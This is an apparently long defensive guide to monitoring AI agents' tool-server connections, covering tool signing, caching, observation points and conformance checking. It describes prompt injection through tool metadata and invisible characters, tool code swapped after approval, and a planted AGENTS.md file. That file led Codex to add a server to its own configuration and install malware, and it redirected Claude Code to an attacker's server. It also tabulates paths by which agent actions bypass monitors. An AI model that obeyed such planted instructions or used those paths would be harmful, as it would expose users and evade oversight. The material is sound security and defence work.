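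A fingerprint that the company computes cannot show who wrote the tool definition. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP in which the provider signs each definition with a private key. The signed text includes the name, description, argument and output schemas, version number and required permissions. Any change to the definition requires a new version and a new signature.

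When the client receives a tool definition, it checks the signature against the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails. It then looks for a stored approval. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool. If the version number matches the stored one, the client compares the hash of the new text with the stored hash. If the hashes differ, it warns the user and asks for approval again. It also asks again if the version number is higher. After an approval, the client stores the new version, hash and permissions.

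ETDI's sample code checks the signature first, then logs a changed hash under an unchanged version number as tampering. Text altered by an outsider would already have failed the signature check, so the warning means that someone with the provider's key signed two different texts under one version number. The provider may have been careless, or somebody may have stolen the key.

The sample code leaves it to local policy whether to accept an older version of a tool definition. If the policy allows it, the code stores it as the approved version. An attacker who cannot forge a signature could exploit this by supplying an old definition with a known fault, since its signature is still valid. For `create_payment`, the company would do better to refuse any version lower than the last one it approved.

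ETDI's main limit is that the signature covers a tool's definition but not its running code. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool that is still labelled version 1.0 after its provider changes the server code to also search the user's documents for financial information. As a partial remedy, they allow the definition to include a hash of the tool's interface contract, the document that specifies which requests the underlying service accepts. If the contract changes, the hash changes and the client asks for approval again. But the wallpaper tool could start searching documents without any change to its contract, and the definition, signature and hashes would all still match.

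The scheme also depends on how clients get public keys. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping them with the client, using a trusted registry, or relying on certificate authorities like those web browsers use. Whoever controls that channel can decide which signatures the client accepts.

### Attested tool-server admission

ETDI signs individual tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a method for approving a whole server. Metere works for Enclawed, which ships the method in its agent software. Metere developed it so that Enclawed's agent could use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers without accepting every tool they offer.

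A participating server publishes a small signed document at a fixed path on its web domain. The document identifies the server and its publisher and states the most sensitive class of data the server may receive, such as public, internal or confidential. The host, or harness, has a protected list of trusted keys and the classes of data that each key's owner may vouch for.

Before the first tool call, the host fetches the document and confirms that it describes an MCP server and carries a signature. It looks up the signer and checks that the signer's key has not expired and that the signer has authority to grant the stated class. It then verifies the signature. Finally, it compares the stated class with the data that the agent is about to send and, if the document lists permitted host names, checks that the server is at one of them. A server cannot promote itself to a higher class, because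 the signer's authority comes from the host's list.

The host also keeps a separate list of permitted tools for each server. If the reader's model requested a mail tool outside that list, the host would block the request before sending anything over the network, even if the server advertised the tool. Enclawed's stricter edition blocks connections that fail these checks, while the open edition only warns. Both record every decision in a tamper-evident log. In Metere's tests, the software rejected every forged document and every disguised tool name. The developer chose these tests, which cover the properties the software was designed to have.

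Metere says that the method does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within the tools it is allowed to offer. The signed part of the document has nine fields, including a version number but no hash of the server's code or tool definitions. Metere treats a definition that changes after admission as a separate problem. Metere also leaves expiry dates and withdrawal for individual documents to future work, so a server could keep presenting an old document for as long as the signer's key remained valid.

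Google does not publish such a document for its Gmail server, so Enclawed uses its own signed extension, which specifies the server's address and the permitted tools. The signature shows that Enclawed chose this server, but Google has not vouched for the address or the tools.

### Signed Agent Cards

If the company's coordinator delegated work to an outside agent over A2A, it would rely on that agent's card for the address. Someone could copy a trusted card and change only the address, and the coordinator would then send the company's data to the new address. Version 1.0 of A2A specifies signatures, which Ghumare describes as a defence.

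The publisher converts the card to canonical form with the JSON Canonicalization Scheme and signs the result in the JSON Web Signature format. The signature's header identifies the key and gives an address where clients can find the publisher's public keys. A client repeats the conversion, obtains the identified key and verifies the signature. If anyone has changed the agent's address since the publisher signed the card, verification fails. The official Python kit provides functions for signing and verifying cards, but the client's developer has to call the verification function.

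A valid signature does not establish that the client should trust the signer. An impostor can copy the card, change the address, sign the copy with a new key and point the header to a key list on the impostor's own domain. A client that fetches keys from whatever address the header gives will find the signature valid. The company therefore needs its own record of which keys belong to which organisation. Ghumare notes that the specification treats the decision to delegate to an organisation as a separate step.

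The signature covers only the card. The organisation could replace the model behind the agent or connect it to new tools without changing the card. A hash of the card is still worth storing because it reveals changes to the skills, addresses and login requirements that the organisation declares.

### How MCP servers announce changes

The July 2026 revision of MCP gives clients two signals about changes to a tool list: a notice from the server and an expiry time on the list.

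A client receives notices only if it subscribes. To do so, it sends a `subscriptions/listen` request naming the kinds of change it wants to hear about, with `toolsListChanged` as the entry for tools. The request opens a long-lived stream. The revision also removed the mechanism for resending messages after a broken connection, so a client that loses the stream should fetch the tool list again when it reconnects, in case it missed a notice.

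The server must also attach a `ttlMs` value to each complete `tools/list` reply, giving the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the reply as fresh and reuse it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching*, a value of zero makes the list stale immediately. A positive value does not guarantee that the list will stay current, because the server may change its tools before the time is up. If a change notice arrives before then, the client should treat the list as stale at once.

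A second field, `cacheScope`, determines who may share a stored copy. A client or gateway may reuse a `private` list only under the same authorisation, while a gateway may store a `public` list and send it to anyone. A monitor that requests the list through a gateway holding a public copy may therefore receive that copy and miss a change.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, servers built with the official Python kit send a `ttlMs` of zero and a private scope unless the developer chooses otherwise. The kit's client stores lists by default when a server sends a positive `ttlMs`, and it keeps any copy for at most 24 hours. A monitor built on this client can request the list in `bypass` mode, which contacts the server without reading or writing the client's cache. The mode affects only that client's cache, so the monitor still needs a route that avoids any copy held by a gateway.

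The server being checked supplies both signals. A careless provider may forget to send notices, and a dishonest one could send none and set the expiry time to 24 hours. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) adds that even an honest notice only prompts the client to replace its out-of-date copy, not to ask the user for approval again.

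For these reasons, the monitor should fetch definitions on its own schedule, but this also relies on what the server returns. Because lists can vary with the credential, a monitor with an administrator's token could see a different list from the reader. A malicious server could also send the monitor the approved definition and the reader a different one. Comparing the approved fingerprint with the definition the harness passed to the model avoids this problem, provided the harness keeps a record of it.

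### How long a change can go unnoticed

Suppose the reader's harness fetches the ledger server's tool list at 09:00:00 with a `ttlMs` of 300,000 (five minutes). The provider changes the description of `get_invoice` at 09:00:01 and sends no notice. The harness may use the old description until 09:05:00, almost five minutes after the change. The new description could take longer to arrive, because the protocol's guidance is for clients to refetch a stale list when they next need it, not in the background. If the reader is idle until 09:20, the harness may not fetch the new list until then.

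Suppose the monitor makes its own check every 60 seconds. If the change comes at a random moment between two checks, the wait for the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 seconds, so the average is 30 seconds. For a fixed interval *T*, the average delay is *T*/2 and the longest is *T*, plus the time the request takes in each case.

MCP requires polling clients to vary the interval between polls slightly, so that they do not all contact a server at once. This makes the average delay before a client notices a change a little longer, because a change at a random time is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. If *T* is the interval, the average delay is the mean of *T*² divided by twice the mean of *T*, or 30.3 seconds for intervals spread evenly between 50 and 70 seconds.

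With fixed 60-second checks, the monitor would usually find the change before the new description reached the reader's model. This assumes that the harness fetches a new list as soon as its five-minute copy expires, and that the times of the change, the checks and the expiry are unrelated. The harness gets the new list first only if its copy expires before the monitor's next check. The probability of this is the monitor's average delay divided by the lifetime of the copy, 30/300, or 10%. In the other 90% of cases, the company has some warning.

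The warning applies only to the definition. A stored list delays when a changed definition reaches the model, but it doesn't affect which code the server runs. If the provider also replaced the code at 09:00:01, the reader's next call would run the new code, even though the harness still held the old description.

Regular checks can also miss a temporary change. If a server alters a definition for 15 seconds and then restores it, a check every 60 seconds has a one-in-four chance of catching it. Checking every 10 seconds would catch it every time and reduce the average detection delay to 5 seconds, but the monitor would send each server 8,640 requests a day instead of 1,440. The company could reserve the shorter interval for the bank server, where a changed tool can cost the most.

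### What the user approves and what the model receives

Many clients ask a person to approve a server's tools before the model can use them. The client displays the tools' names, and sometimes their descriptions, for approval, then sends the definitions to the model by a separate route. Rashidi found that MCP does not require the approval screen to match the definitions the model receives. The protocol also does not require a client to ask for approval again when a definition changes.

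Rashidi built a working client and server and tried eight ways of putting harmful instructions into tool information, including descriptions, argument schemas and tool names. All eight reached the text that a client would pass to the model. A simple keyword filter missed four of them. One of those four was also invisible on the approval screen because it used characters that the model receives but ordinary screens do not display. The results were the same with three separately written server libraries, which suggests that the cause is in the protocol rather than one company's software.

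The experiment did not measure how often models obey such instructions. It also used Rashidi's own simplified approval screen and filter, so it does not show how any particular product performs. The protocol did not force renewed approval in any of the eight cases, but only one case involved a definition that changed after approval. That finding therefore rests mainly on the specification, which does not require renewed approval.

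Rashidi proposes a remedy for each gap. The approval screen should show exactly what the model will receive, with a visible mark for any character it cannot draw. If it cannot do this, the client should refuse the definition. The client should also store a hash of the approved definition and ask again if the server later returns a different one under the same name. Both measures are needed because the hash preserves a bad approval if the person could not see the whole definition, and without a hash the provider can replace the definition after the person approves it.

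The company's monitor can apply both remedies without waiting for the client's developer. It can compute the fingerprint from the bytes the server sent, including any invisible characters, and reject any definition that contains such characters before a person reviews it.

### Updates to code after approval

A fingerprint of a tool's definition cannot detect a change to the code behind it. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote a harmless tool, installed it in seven agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and then replaced its code while keeping the same name, description and arguments. In all seven programs, the earlier approval carried over to the new code. Some of the programs asked the user to confirm each call, but this step did not check the code that would run.

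An approval can also cover more than the user intended even when the code has not changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test by Ox Security in which a Claude Code user gave a server permanent permission after it requested a harmless file. The server then obtained a sensitive file without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of a permanent permission.

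Kan and colleagues tested three ways of checking an update. A hash of the code detects every change but cannot distinguish a harmful change from a repair. If an operator freezes the approved version, even security fixes have to wait for approval. The third check accepted an update if the new file was similar enough to the old one. The most lenient similarity threshold that blocked all three harmful updates also rejected 22 of the 40 legitimate ones.

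Code review by a language model caught nearly all the harmful updates when the code was readable, but missed most of them when it was hard to read. It also rejected a few harmless updates whose code was hard to read. The third method was to run the update in isolation and watch what it did. In the main test, this flagged every harmful update and no harmless ones. However, this method shows only what the tool does under the test's inputs and conditions, and some harmful behaviour did not appear under them. It also took about six times as long as code review.

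These were controlled tests with a small number of tools, so the proportions may differ for software in general use. The finding about approvals doesn't depend on those proportions. Kan and colleagues conclude that an approval should apply only to the exact code that someone examined, so that any change to the code or its dependencies cancels it. They add that this is only a partial solution, because the rightful maintainer can sign and publish a harmful update that passes every check of origin. They also recommend limiting which files and network addresses a tool can reach while it runs.

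For the accounts-payable company, this means storing two kinds of fingerprint for each server it runs, one for each tool's definition and one for the installed code and its dependencies. If the ledger server's code fingerprint changes while the definitions stay the same, the maintenance record should contain a matching entry. For a server that another company hosts, the code fingerprint is unavailable and should be marked as such.

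### Ox Security's figures on hosted and malicious servers

Ox Security has published figures on how often this second fingerprint is missing. For its report *Plug and Pray*, it analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from the package registries npm and Python's PyPI, and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills (instructions that an agent loads). Infosecurity Magazine reports that 67% of the MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled, where outsiders could not verify the code, and that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox observed.

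Neither percentage is a share of the 542,207 total, which includes all four kinds of component. The magazine's article does not state how many MCP servers Ox analysed or how many servers each percentage is based on. Two other figures in the article, 22% for harmful instructions and 16% for code that runs on installation, are shares of the servers that Ox flagged. The 82% is probably also a share of flagged or malicious servers, since otherwise four in five MCP servers would be malicious.

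Comparing fingerprints can reveal that a safe tool has become harmful, but a tool that was harmful from the start will keep matching its first fingerprint. If most malicious servers are harmful from the start, the review before first approval will stop more of them than any later comparison.

Ox's separate study of server addresses reports its totals more clearly. It found 5,095 distinct host names among 15,465 listed servers. Of those names, 15.6% led to machines outside the United States, and 0.45%, or about 23, passed through services that people use to expose a personal computer to the internet. The company's article gives the number of source registries as five, while Infosecurity Magazine gives three. A server abroad or on a personal computer is not necessarily malicious.

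Ox sells products that address the problems it reports. Its counts may still be right, but they depend heavily on its own definitions of "flagged" and "malicious". Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites an academic study of 64,611 MCP servers in which existing scanners rated 96.89% as risky. The study found those ratings unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. If an operator used scanner ratings as the test for approval, the choice of scanner would determine whether most servers were accepted or rejected. For an important server, such as one that can send payments, the company would do better to obtain the code, review it and run its own copy, which also makes the code fingerprint available.

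## Choosing where to watch for connections

The accounts-payable company now has eleven permitted links and a fingerprint for each approved tool. Its monitor still needs records of what the agents connect to, and no single place in the system produces all of them. A configuration file on the reader's machine gives the ledger server's address but doesn't show that the reader fetched an invoice at 09:14. The operating system can record the connection to the ledger machine, but not whether the reader called `get_invoice` or `mark_paid`.

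| Observation point | Stages it records | Fields it can fill | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Configured | Server, address or launch command, credential | Entries that no agent uses |
| Gateway | Listed, called | Component, fingerprint, address, credential, time | Little, apart from repeated requests |
| Harness hooks | Shown, called, and the other two if the developer adds them | Agent, role, component, fingerprint, time | Little |
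| Application traces | Mainly called | Component, time, and agent and role if the developer labels them | Little, but traces may be missing |
| Kernel sensor | Program launches and connections, without the stage | Address, time | Every program on the machine |
| Network logs | Connections, without the stage | Address, time | Every program on the network |

### Configuration files

Configuration files are easy to read and give the earliest evidence of a connection. An inventory program can record every tool server in them, with its address or launch command and usually a reference to a credential. It cannot record tool names, which appear only at the listed stage. If several agents share a file, it also cannot record which agent a connection belongs to. The time a new entry was added is only approximate, because a program that reads the file at 09:00 and 10:00 can place the change only within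 that hour.

The inventory has to include files inside projects, because some harnesses start tool servers listed in those files. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026), the security company Adversa AI tested the command-line coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, and found that all four read tool-server entries from files that come with a project and start those servers once the user agrees to trust the folder. The servers run before the model has produced any output, so a log of tool calls would still be empty when the entry and the new process already exist. On a build server, where Claude Code runs without a terminal, the trust prompt never appears, so the company using it would have to check a project's files before the job starts.

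Most of the noise comes from old entries that nobody has deleted. The files also omit any server that a user passes to the harness as a command-line option.

### Gateways after MCP's stateless revision

A gateway is in the path of both list requests and tool calls, so it can record the listed and called stages. It can fingerprint each definition in the server's `tools/list` reply and log the tool, credential and time of each call. It cannot record which definitions the harness then showed to the model. If the harness reuses a stored list, the gateway receives no list request, so a missing request doesn't mean that the agent had no tools.

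Ordinary gateways also miss local servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes how a harness launches such a server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. These messages never cross the network, so a gateway can record them only if the operator deliberately routes the local server through it.

For remote servers, the July 2026 revision of MCP changed what a gateway can learn from each request. Under the previous version, a client first sent an `initialize` request with its name and version. The server replied with a session identifier, which the client repeated in every later request. The revision removed both this handshake and the identifier. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a call to a tool named `search`. This used to take two requests, and the tool's name appeared only in the body of the second. It now takes one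 request, with `tools/call` in the `Mcp-Method` header and `search` in the `Mcp-Name` header.

This improves individual records, because a gateway that restarts in the middle of the day can identify the next call without having recorded a handshake or read any invoice data. However, the arguments normally remain in the body. To enforce a rule that permits a payment only after a match for the same invoice, the gateway needs the invoice number, so it must either read the body or rely on an option in the revision that copies chosen arguments into headers.

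Grouping the records is harder without the session identifier, which let the monitor collect all the requests one client had made to a server. If two readers now share a token, the protocol requires no field that would let the gateway separate their calls. Some servers issue their own identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. A gateway that reads the arguments can use this identifier to link calls to the same server.

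One tool call may also produce several log entries. If a server needs confirmation before it finishes a call, it returns a reply marked `input_required`, and the client sends the original call again with the answer. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must also send a new request with a new request ID, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Two log entries for `create_payment` could therefore represent one payment or two. The gateway should store replies as well as requests, so that investigators can identify calls repeated after an `input_required` reply. After a broken connection, the bank's records may be the only way to tell whether there was one payment or two.

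The revision requires servers to reject a request whose headers and body don't match. A gateway that reads only headers depends on the server for this check, and should at least record whether the server accepted the request. None of this helps with local servers that use standard input and output, because their messages have no HTTP headers. The company's monitor must also parse the older format while any of its clients still use it.

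### Harness hooks and application traces

A hook is code that the harness runs at a fixed point, for example just before it carries out a tool call. The harness tracks which agent is running and which definitions it has put into the model's context, so a hook can fill in the agent and role fields and record the shown stage. A hook also covers local servers and tools built into the harness.

A control's position inside the harness affects what it can inspect. In the comparison in *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), the harness's own permission check has the tool name, the arguments and the session, while a policy engine attached where the harness carries out the call has only the argument values. Using the policy engine would therefore leave the component field blank.

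A hook covers only actions that pass through the harness's dispatcher, the part that carries out the model's tool calls. If a tool starts a background program, the hook can record the start but not the connections the program opens later. A different agent program on the same machine has its own harness and produces no record unless somebody adds hooks there too.

Application traces connect the harness's records with those of other programs. A trace follows one piece of work through several programs and consists of spans, one for each step, which all carry the same trace identifier. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for producing traces. The July 2026 revision of MCP documents the field names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, which carry the identifier and related data. According to Model Context Protocol, fixing these names allows a trace that begins in the host application to follow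 a tool call through the client library and the MCP server to whatever the server calls next. The reader's call to `get_invoice` and the ledger's database query could then appear in one trace.

Traces mainly record calls, though a developer can add spans for listing tools or showing them to the model. The agent and role appear only if the harness attaches them. The trace breaks at any program that does not pass on the trace identifier.

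Operators often keep only a sample of traces to save storage. A sample is enough to find slow requests, but not to reliably find a single forbidden call. If the company kept a random 10% of its traces, there would be a 90% chance that it discarded the trace of any one call to `add_payee`. The company should keep every trace that contains a tool call and sample the rest.

### Kernel sensors

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and make network connections. On Linux, a feature called eBPF lets an operator attach small programs to these events inside the kernel. Tetragon and Falco use eBPF to record process activity for software in general. Such a sensor can record a connection whichever library or script opened it, including connections from background programs that a harness hook misses.

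The record contains file paths, network addresses and the history of the process, but no tool names or message content. If the coordinator, reader and payer run inside one process, their events all have the same process number. The sensor also records every other program on the machine. Limiting it to the harness and the programs it starts removes much of this noise, but the sensor then misses jobs that the agent hands to the system's scheduler, because they run outside that group of processes.

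AgentSight, another eBPF tool, narrows this gap. According to Toyoda and colleagues, it intercepts both kernel events and traffic to the language model, then matches the two. Requests to the model contain the tool definitions in its context, so this method could in principle record the shown stage without changing the harness.

### Network logs and unregistered servers

Firewall logs and similar records show which machine opened a connection, which address it contacted and when. They cannot distinguish list requests from tool calls on an encrypted MCP connection, because the client sends both to the same address. The reader and the payer both connect to port 8443 on the ledger machine, so a permitted `get_invoice` call and a forbidden `mark_paid` call from the reader would look the same.

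Network scans cover machines on which nobody has installed a sensor, so they can help find unregistered or "shadow" tool servers, which someone runs without entering them in the operator's inventory. Searching by port number is not enough, since MCP servers don't use predictable ports. Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, up to 4,110 in a run, and tested each one for the MCP protocol. Four runs in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers on the public internet.

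A company could do something similar on its own network. A scanner would take candidate addresses from the network log and send each one a `server/discover` request, which every server on the new revision must support. Older servers need the `initialize` request instead. The scan has to be frequent because servers can disappear quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared by the next, about 72 hours later. Internal servers may last longer than these public ones, but a monthly scan would still miss a server that an employee ran for an afternoon.

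A network scan would not find the employee's Slack server if it ran locally, because the server would not listen on the network. The harness's configuration file would list the server, and a kernel sensor could record its launch. The network log would show the machine connecting to Slack, but the ordinary chat program also makes that connection.

### guardscope's measurements of coverage

An operator can test which actions a control covers instead of inferring coverage from the control's position. Toyoda and colleagues' framework, guardscope, runs such tests on controls that check agents' actions at runtime. It distinguishes 15 paths by which an action can take effect and eight placements for a control. The first placement has no control, three use gateways, three put checks inside the harness (one with a gateway in front), and the last puts the control in the kernel.

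guardscope gives each combination a verdict. An action is "checked" if it crosses a point where the control evaluates it. It is "bypassed" if it crosses no such point and nothing stops it, which does not imply that anyone tried to evade the control. It is "prevented" if something outside the policy stops it, such as a network filter. Some verdicts depend on how the operator has wired the system together.

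| Action path | Gateway for HTTP servers | Gateway for all tool servers, direct traffic blocked | Checks inside the harness | Kernel | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-memory tool inside the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed | No |
| File or network operation by the harness process itself | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Yes |
| Program that the harness launches | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | No |
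| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked | Yes |
| Connection through a local helper program | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | No |
| Tool call over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Yes |
| Tool call over standard input and output | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked | Yes |
| Tool call over another local channel | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked | No |
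| Tool-server call from inside another tool | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked | No |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked | No |
| Job handed to a scheduler | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends | No |
| Background program that outlives its call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | No |
| Effect of model output without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Bypassed | Checked | No |
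| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked | No |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | No |

In this analysis, monitoring in the kernel covers 13 paths outright, a check inside the harness covers five, and a plain gateway covers one. Five paths cannot be covered from anywhere outside the kernel, even by combining gateways and harness checks. Adding a gateway to harness hooks covers no further paths, but it gives the operator more detail, such as the credential, about calls the hooks already record.

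The analysis is inconsistent about two paths, calls from inside another tool and protocol requests other than tool calls. It treats them as paths that a gateway alone might check, but marks them as bypassed when a gateway and harness checks work together. A combination should cover at least as much as its parts. The conclusion about requests from a tool server also needs to be reconsidered for servers on the new MCP revision, because these requests now travel inside the reply to a client's call, where a gateway that reads replies could record them.

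To test the predictions, Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed script of 15 actions through a real harness, without a language model, so that every run contained the same actions. Before each run, the framework issued an action that the control had to refuse, and continued only when the refusal appeared in the control's records. During the run, a separate eBPF sensor, Tracee, recorded what happened in the kernel. The framework then compared the two sets of records and accepted a refusal as genuine only if the kernel record contained no sign of the refused action.

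The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths. Seven actions were tool calls, over HTTP or standard input and output. The other eight wrote files, started processes, read credentials or opened direct network connections. A plain gateway recorded decisions about only the HTTP tool calls, and the counts were the same with two separately written harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw. A gateway combined with harness checks evaluated all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without evaluation. Blocking direct traffic prevented both direct network actions, which the kernel record confirmed.

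The kernel result was much weaker than the table suggests. ActPlane, the kernel control in the test, checked seven actions, but eight others bypassed it, including all seven tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues regard the kernel's verdicts as an upper limit that a product reaches only if it watches the right events. The measured result matters more than that limit to an operator choosing a product.

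The verdicts for the other eleven paths, including every "depends", rest on analysis alone. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussions with two AI models, and nobody has shown that it is complete. A "checked" verdict doesn't mean that the control made the right decision. In the test, the script fixed each action's target in advance, so the framework could match a kernel event to the action that caused it. A live system lacks this advantage, so the company's monitor would have to work out which action caused each event.

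### A server added by the agent itself

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a file, planted on a customer's computer, with instructions for a coding agent to install a malicious package. The file was named `AGENTS.md`, which several coding agents look for when they start in a folder. It was in the Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without a click. Forever's software stopped the installation.

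Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that when the firm's researchers repeated the attack, OpenAI's Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package. The settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that the change added a new server named "project tools" to `~/.codex/config.toml`, which means Codex had connected itself to an unknown component.

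Forever's researchers say that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the package. Forever sells monitoring for agents, and KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) cautions that nobody has checked its figures independently. The success rate makes little difference to where to watch, because even one such entry needs to be detected.

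Comparing the settings file with the inventory would have found the new server at the configured stage, whether or not any agent had called it. It would not have shown whether Codex or the user wrote the entry. A check every minute might have been too late to stop the installation but could still have reported the server before the next session. The researchers recommend doing this check manually, by looking in agents' settings for servers or addresses that the user did not add.

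A kernel sensor could have recorded Codex's process opening the settings file for writing, the package installation that followed, and the launch of the added command in later sessions. It would not have recorded the text of the entry. Programs save their own settings for ordinary reasons, so the write alone is weak evidence. Combined with the file comparison, the record of the write shows what changed and which process changed it.

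A harness hook might have recorded the model's request to edit the file, including the new text. But according to guardscope's analysis, harness checks can't reach file operations that run inside the harness process, such as those of Claude Code's file-editing tools. An operator can test a particular harness by asking the agent to edit a scratch file and checking whether the hook recorded the request. Application traces would have contained the edit only if the harness produced a span for it.

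A gateway for remote tool servers would not have recorded the edit to a local file or the launch of a local command. A network log could have recorded a connection to the npm package registry, but developers' machines routinely connect to npm.

The researchers also wrote their own file for Claude Code. In about half of their tests, the agent changed a setting so that its requests to the model went to a server the researchers controlled. An inventory limited to tool servers would have missed this change because it added no tool server. The inventory should therefore also include the model's address. The network log is more useful here because it would contain an unfamiliar destination.

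Watching instruction files can give an earlier warning than watching the connections themselves. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a compromised software library wrote an `AGENTS.md` file that redirected Codex. NVIDIA recommends protecting these files with endpoint security tools and monitoring them for unexpected changes.

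### Observation points for the accounts-payable company

Suppose the company runs all three agents in one harness program on a Linux machine and reaches its mail, ledger and bank servers over HTTP. These details and the records below are invented.

The company should start with harness hooks. Many of its forbidden links involve a tool that another agent uses legitimately, and because all three agents run in one program, only the harness's records reliably show which agent made a call. A gateway should come next because it records calls independently of the harness, shows which credential was used, and can block calls. Checking the configuration files every minute takes few resources. The company also needs a kernel sensor on this one machine, limited to the harness, the programs it starts and any change to its configuration files. The existing firewall log can show whether other machines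 connect to the three tool servers.

When reader instance 7 calls `get_invoice`, three of these sources might produce records:

| Source | Time | What it records | Value for matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness hook | 09:14:05.12 | Reader, instance 7; `get_invoice` on the ledger server; definition fingerprint | Trace `51d0`, process 4127 |
| Kernel sensor | 09:14:05.14 | Connection to the gateway | Process 4127 |
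| Gateway | 09:14:05.15 | `get_invoice`; ledger machine, port 8443; ledger token for readers | Trace `51d0` |

The trace identifier links the hook's record to the gateway's, and the process number links the hook's record to the kernel's. The combined record fills all seven fields. The kernel event is the least dependable of the three because a harness can send many calls over one open connection, so most of those calls will have no connection event of their own.

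Without a trace identifier, the monitor would have to match the hook and gateway records by tool, credential and time. Suppose three readers share a token, and each calls `get_invoice` at random moments, on average every 10 seconds. For any one reader's call, the other two readers together make 0.2 calls a second. If the monitor accepts any match within half a second on either side, the chance that at least one of their calls falls in that one-second window is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. Narrowing the window to 0.1 seconds reduces the chance to about 2%, but the clocks on the two machines must then agree closely. Giving each reader its own token would remove the ambiguity without relying on clocks.

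Unmatched records are also evidence. A gateway record with no hook record may mean that another program is using the reader's token. A hook record with no gateway record may mean that the call failed before it left the machine or that it took another route. The kernel record can help show which happened. If the kernel sensor reports a new program under the harness and no hook record explains it, somebody should check the configuration files for a local server. Records can arrive late, so the monitor should wait a few seconds before treating one as unmatched.

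A lost record produces the same mismatch as an unauthorised connection, so the company needs to know that its sources are working. It can borrow guardscope's precaution of testing a refusal before each run. Early each morning, a script in the harness could call `mark_paid` as the reader, using a nonexistent invoice number so that the call is harmless even if it gets through. The hook and the gateway should each record the call, and the gateway should refuse it. If a record is missing, someone can repair the fault before the agents start on the day's invoices.

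## Comparing the connections seen with those allowed

The accounts-payable company's monitor now has to compare the connection records with the company's rules and the fingerprints of its approved tools. Software architects call this kind of comparison conformance checking, and their method works for agents with a few changes.

### Reflexion models

Engineers often reason about a program from a sketch of boxes and arrows, and the sketch is usually wrong somewhere. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, gave a way to find out where. An engineer supplies the sketch as a set of arrows *H* between boxes. A tool extracts a list *S* of links from the source code, such as "this function calls that one". The engineer also writes a mapping *M*, which assigns items in the code to boxes. A program then applies the mapping to both ends of every link in *S*, which produces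 a second set of arrows, *M*(*S*), between the same boxes. Comparing the two sets gives three groups:

- **Convergences**, *H* ∩ *M*(*S*): arrows in both the sketch and the code.
- **Divergences**, *M*(*S*) \ *H*: arrows in the code but not in the sketch.
- **Absences**, *H* \ *M*(*S*): arrows in the sketch but not in the code.

In one trial, a developer who knew how Unix systems manage memory studied NetBSD, an unfamiliar version of Unix with 250,000 lines of code. The tool extracted more than 15,000 calls. The mapping took seven lines, because a pattern such as "any file with `pager` in its name" covers many functions. The developer worked through several rounds of comparison in an hour. One divergence was a group of calls from the file system to the pager. The developer concluded that the file system contained optimisations that rely on the pager's information. This divergence came from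 an omission in the sketch, not a fault in the code.

A divergence therefore shows that the connections seen and the rules disagree, but not which is wrong. For its own system, the company has decided in advance that the rules are authoritative and that connections are denied by default. Every divergence is therefore an unauthorised connection, even if the right response turns out to be changing the rules.

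The mapping needs more care in a security monitor than in a design review. If an item in the code matches no line of the mapping, its links drop out of *M*(*S*) and appear in none of the three groups. The NetBSD developer left out the input and output code because it was of no interest. The company's mapping has no line for the employee's Slack server, so a literal copy of the method would discard that server's records, which the company needs. The monitor should instead assign every unrecognised component to a box labelled "unknown", with no arrow in *H* leading to it.

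### Conformance checking at run time

Source code shows which calls a program can make, but an agent's model chooses its calls while it runs, so the list *S* has to come from records of the running system. In *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models*, Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1997) added calls recorded during a run of the gcc compiler to those extracted from its code. They warned that an engineer's confidence in a comparison based on recorded calls depends on the test data used to produce them.

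*Behavior-Based Architecture Conformance Checking* (Nicolaescu, 2018) describes ARAMIS, which uses only recorded behaviour. The architect writes down the system's units and the rules for communication between them. An existing monitoring tool records interactions while the system runs. ARAMIS maps the caller and callee of each interaction to units and checks the result against the rules.

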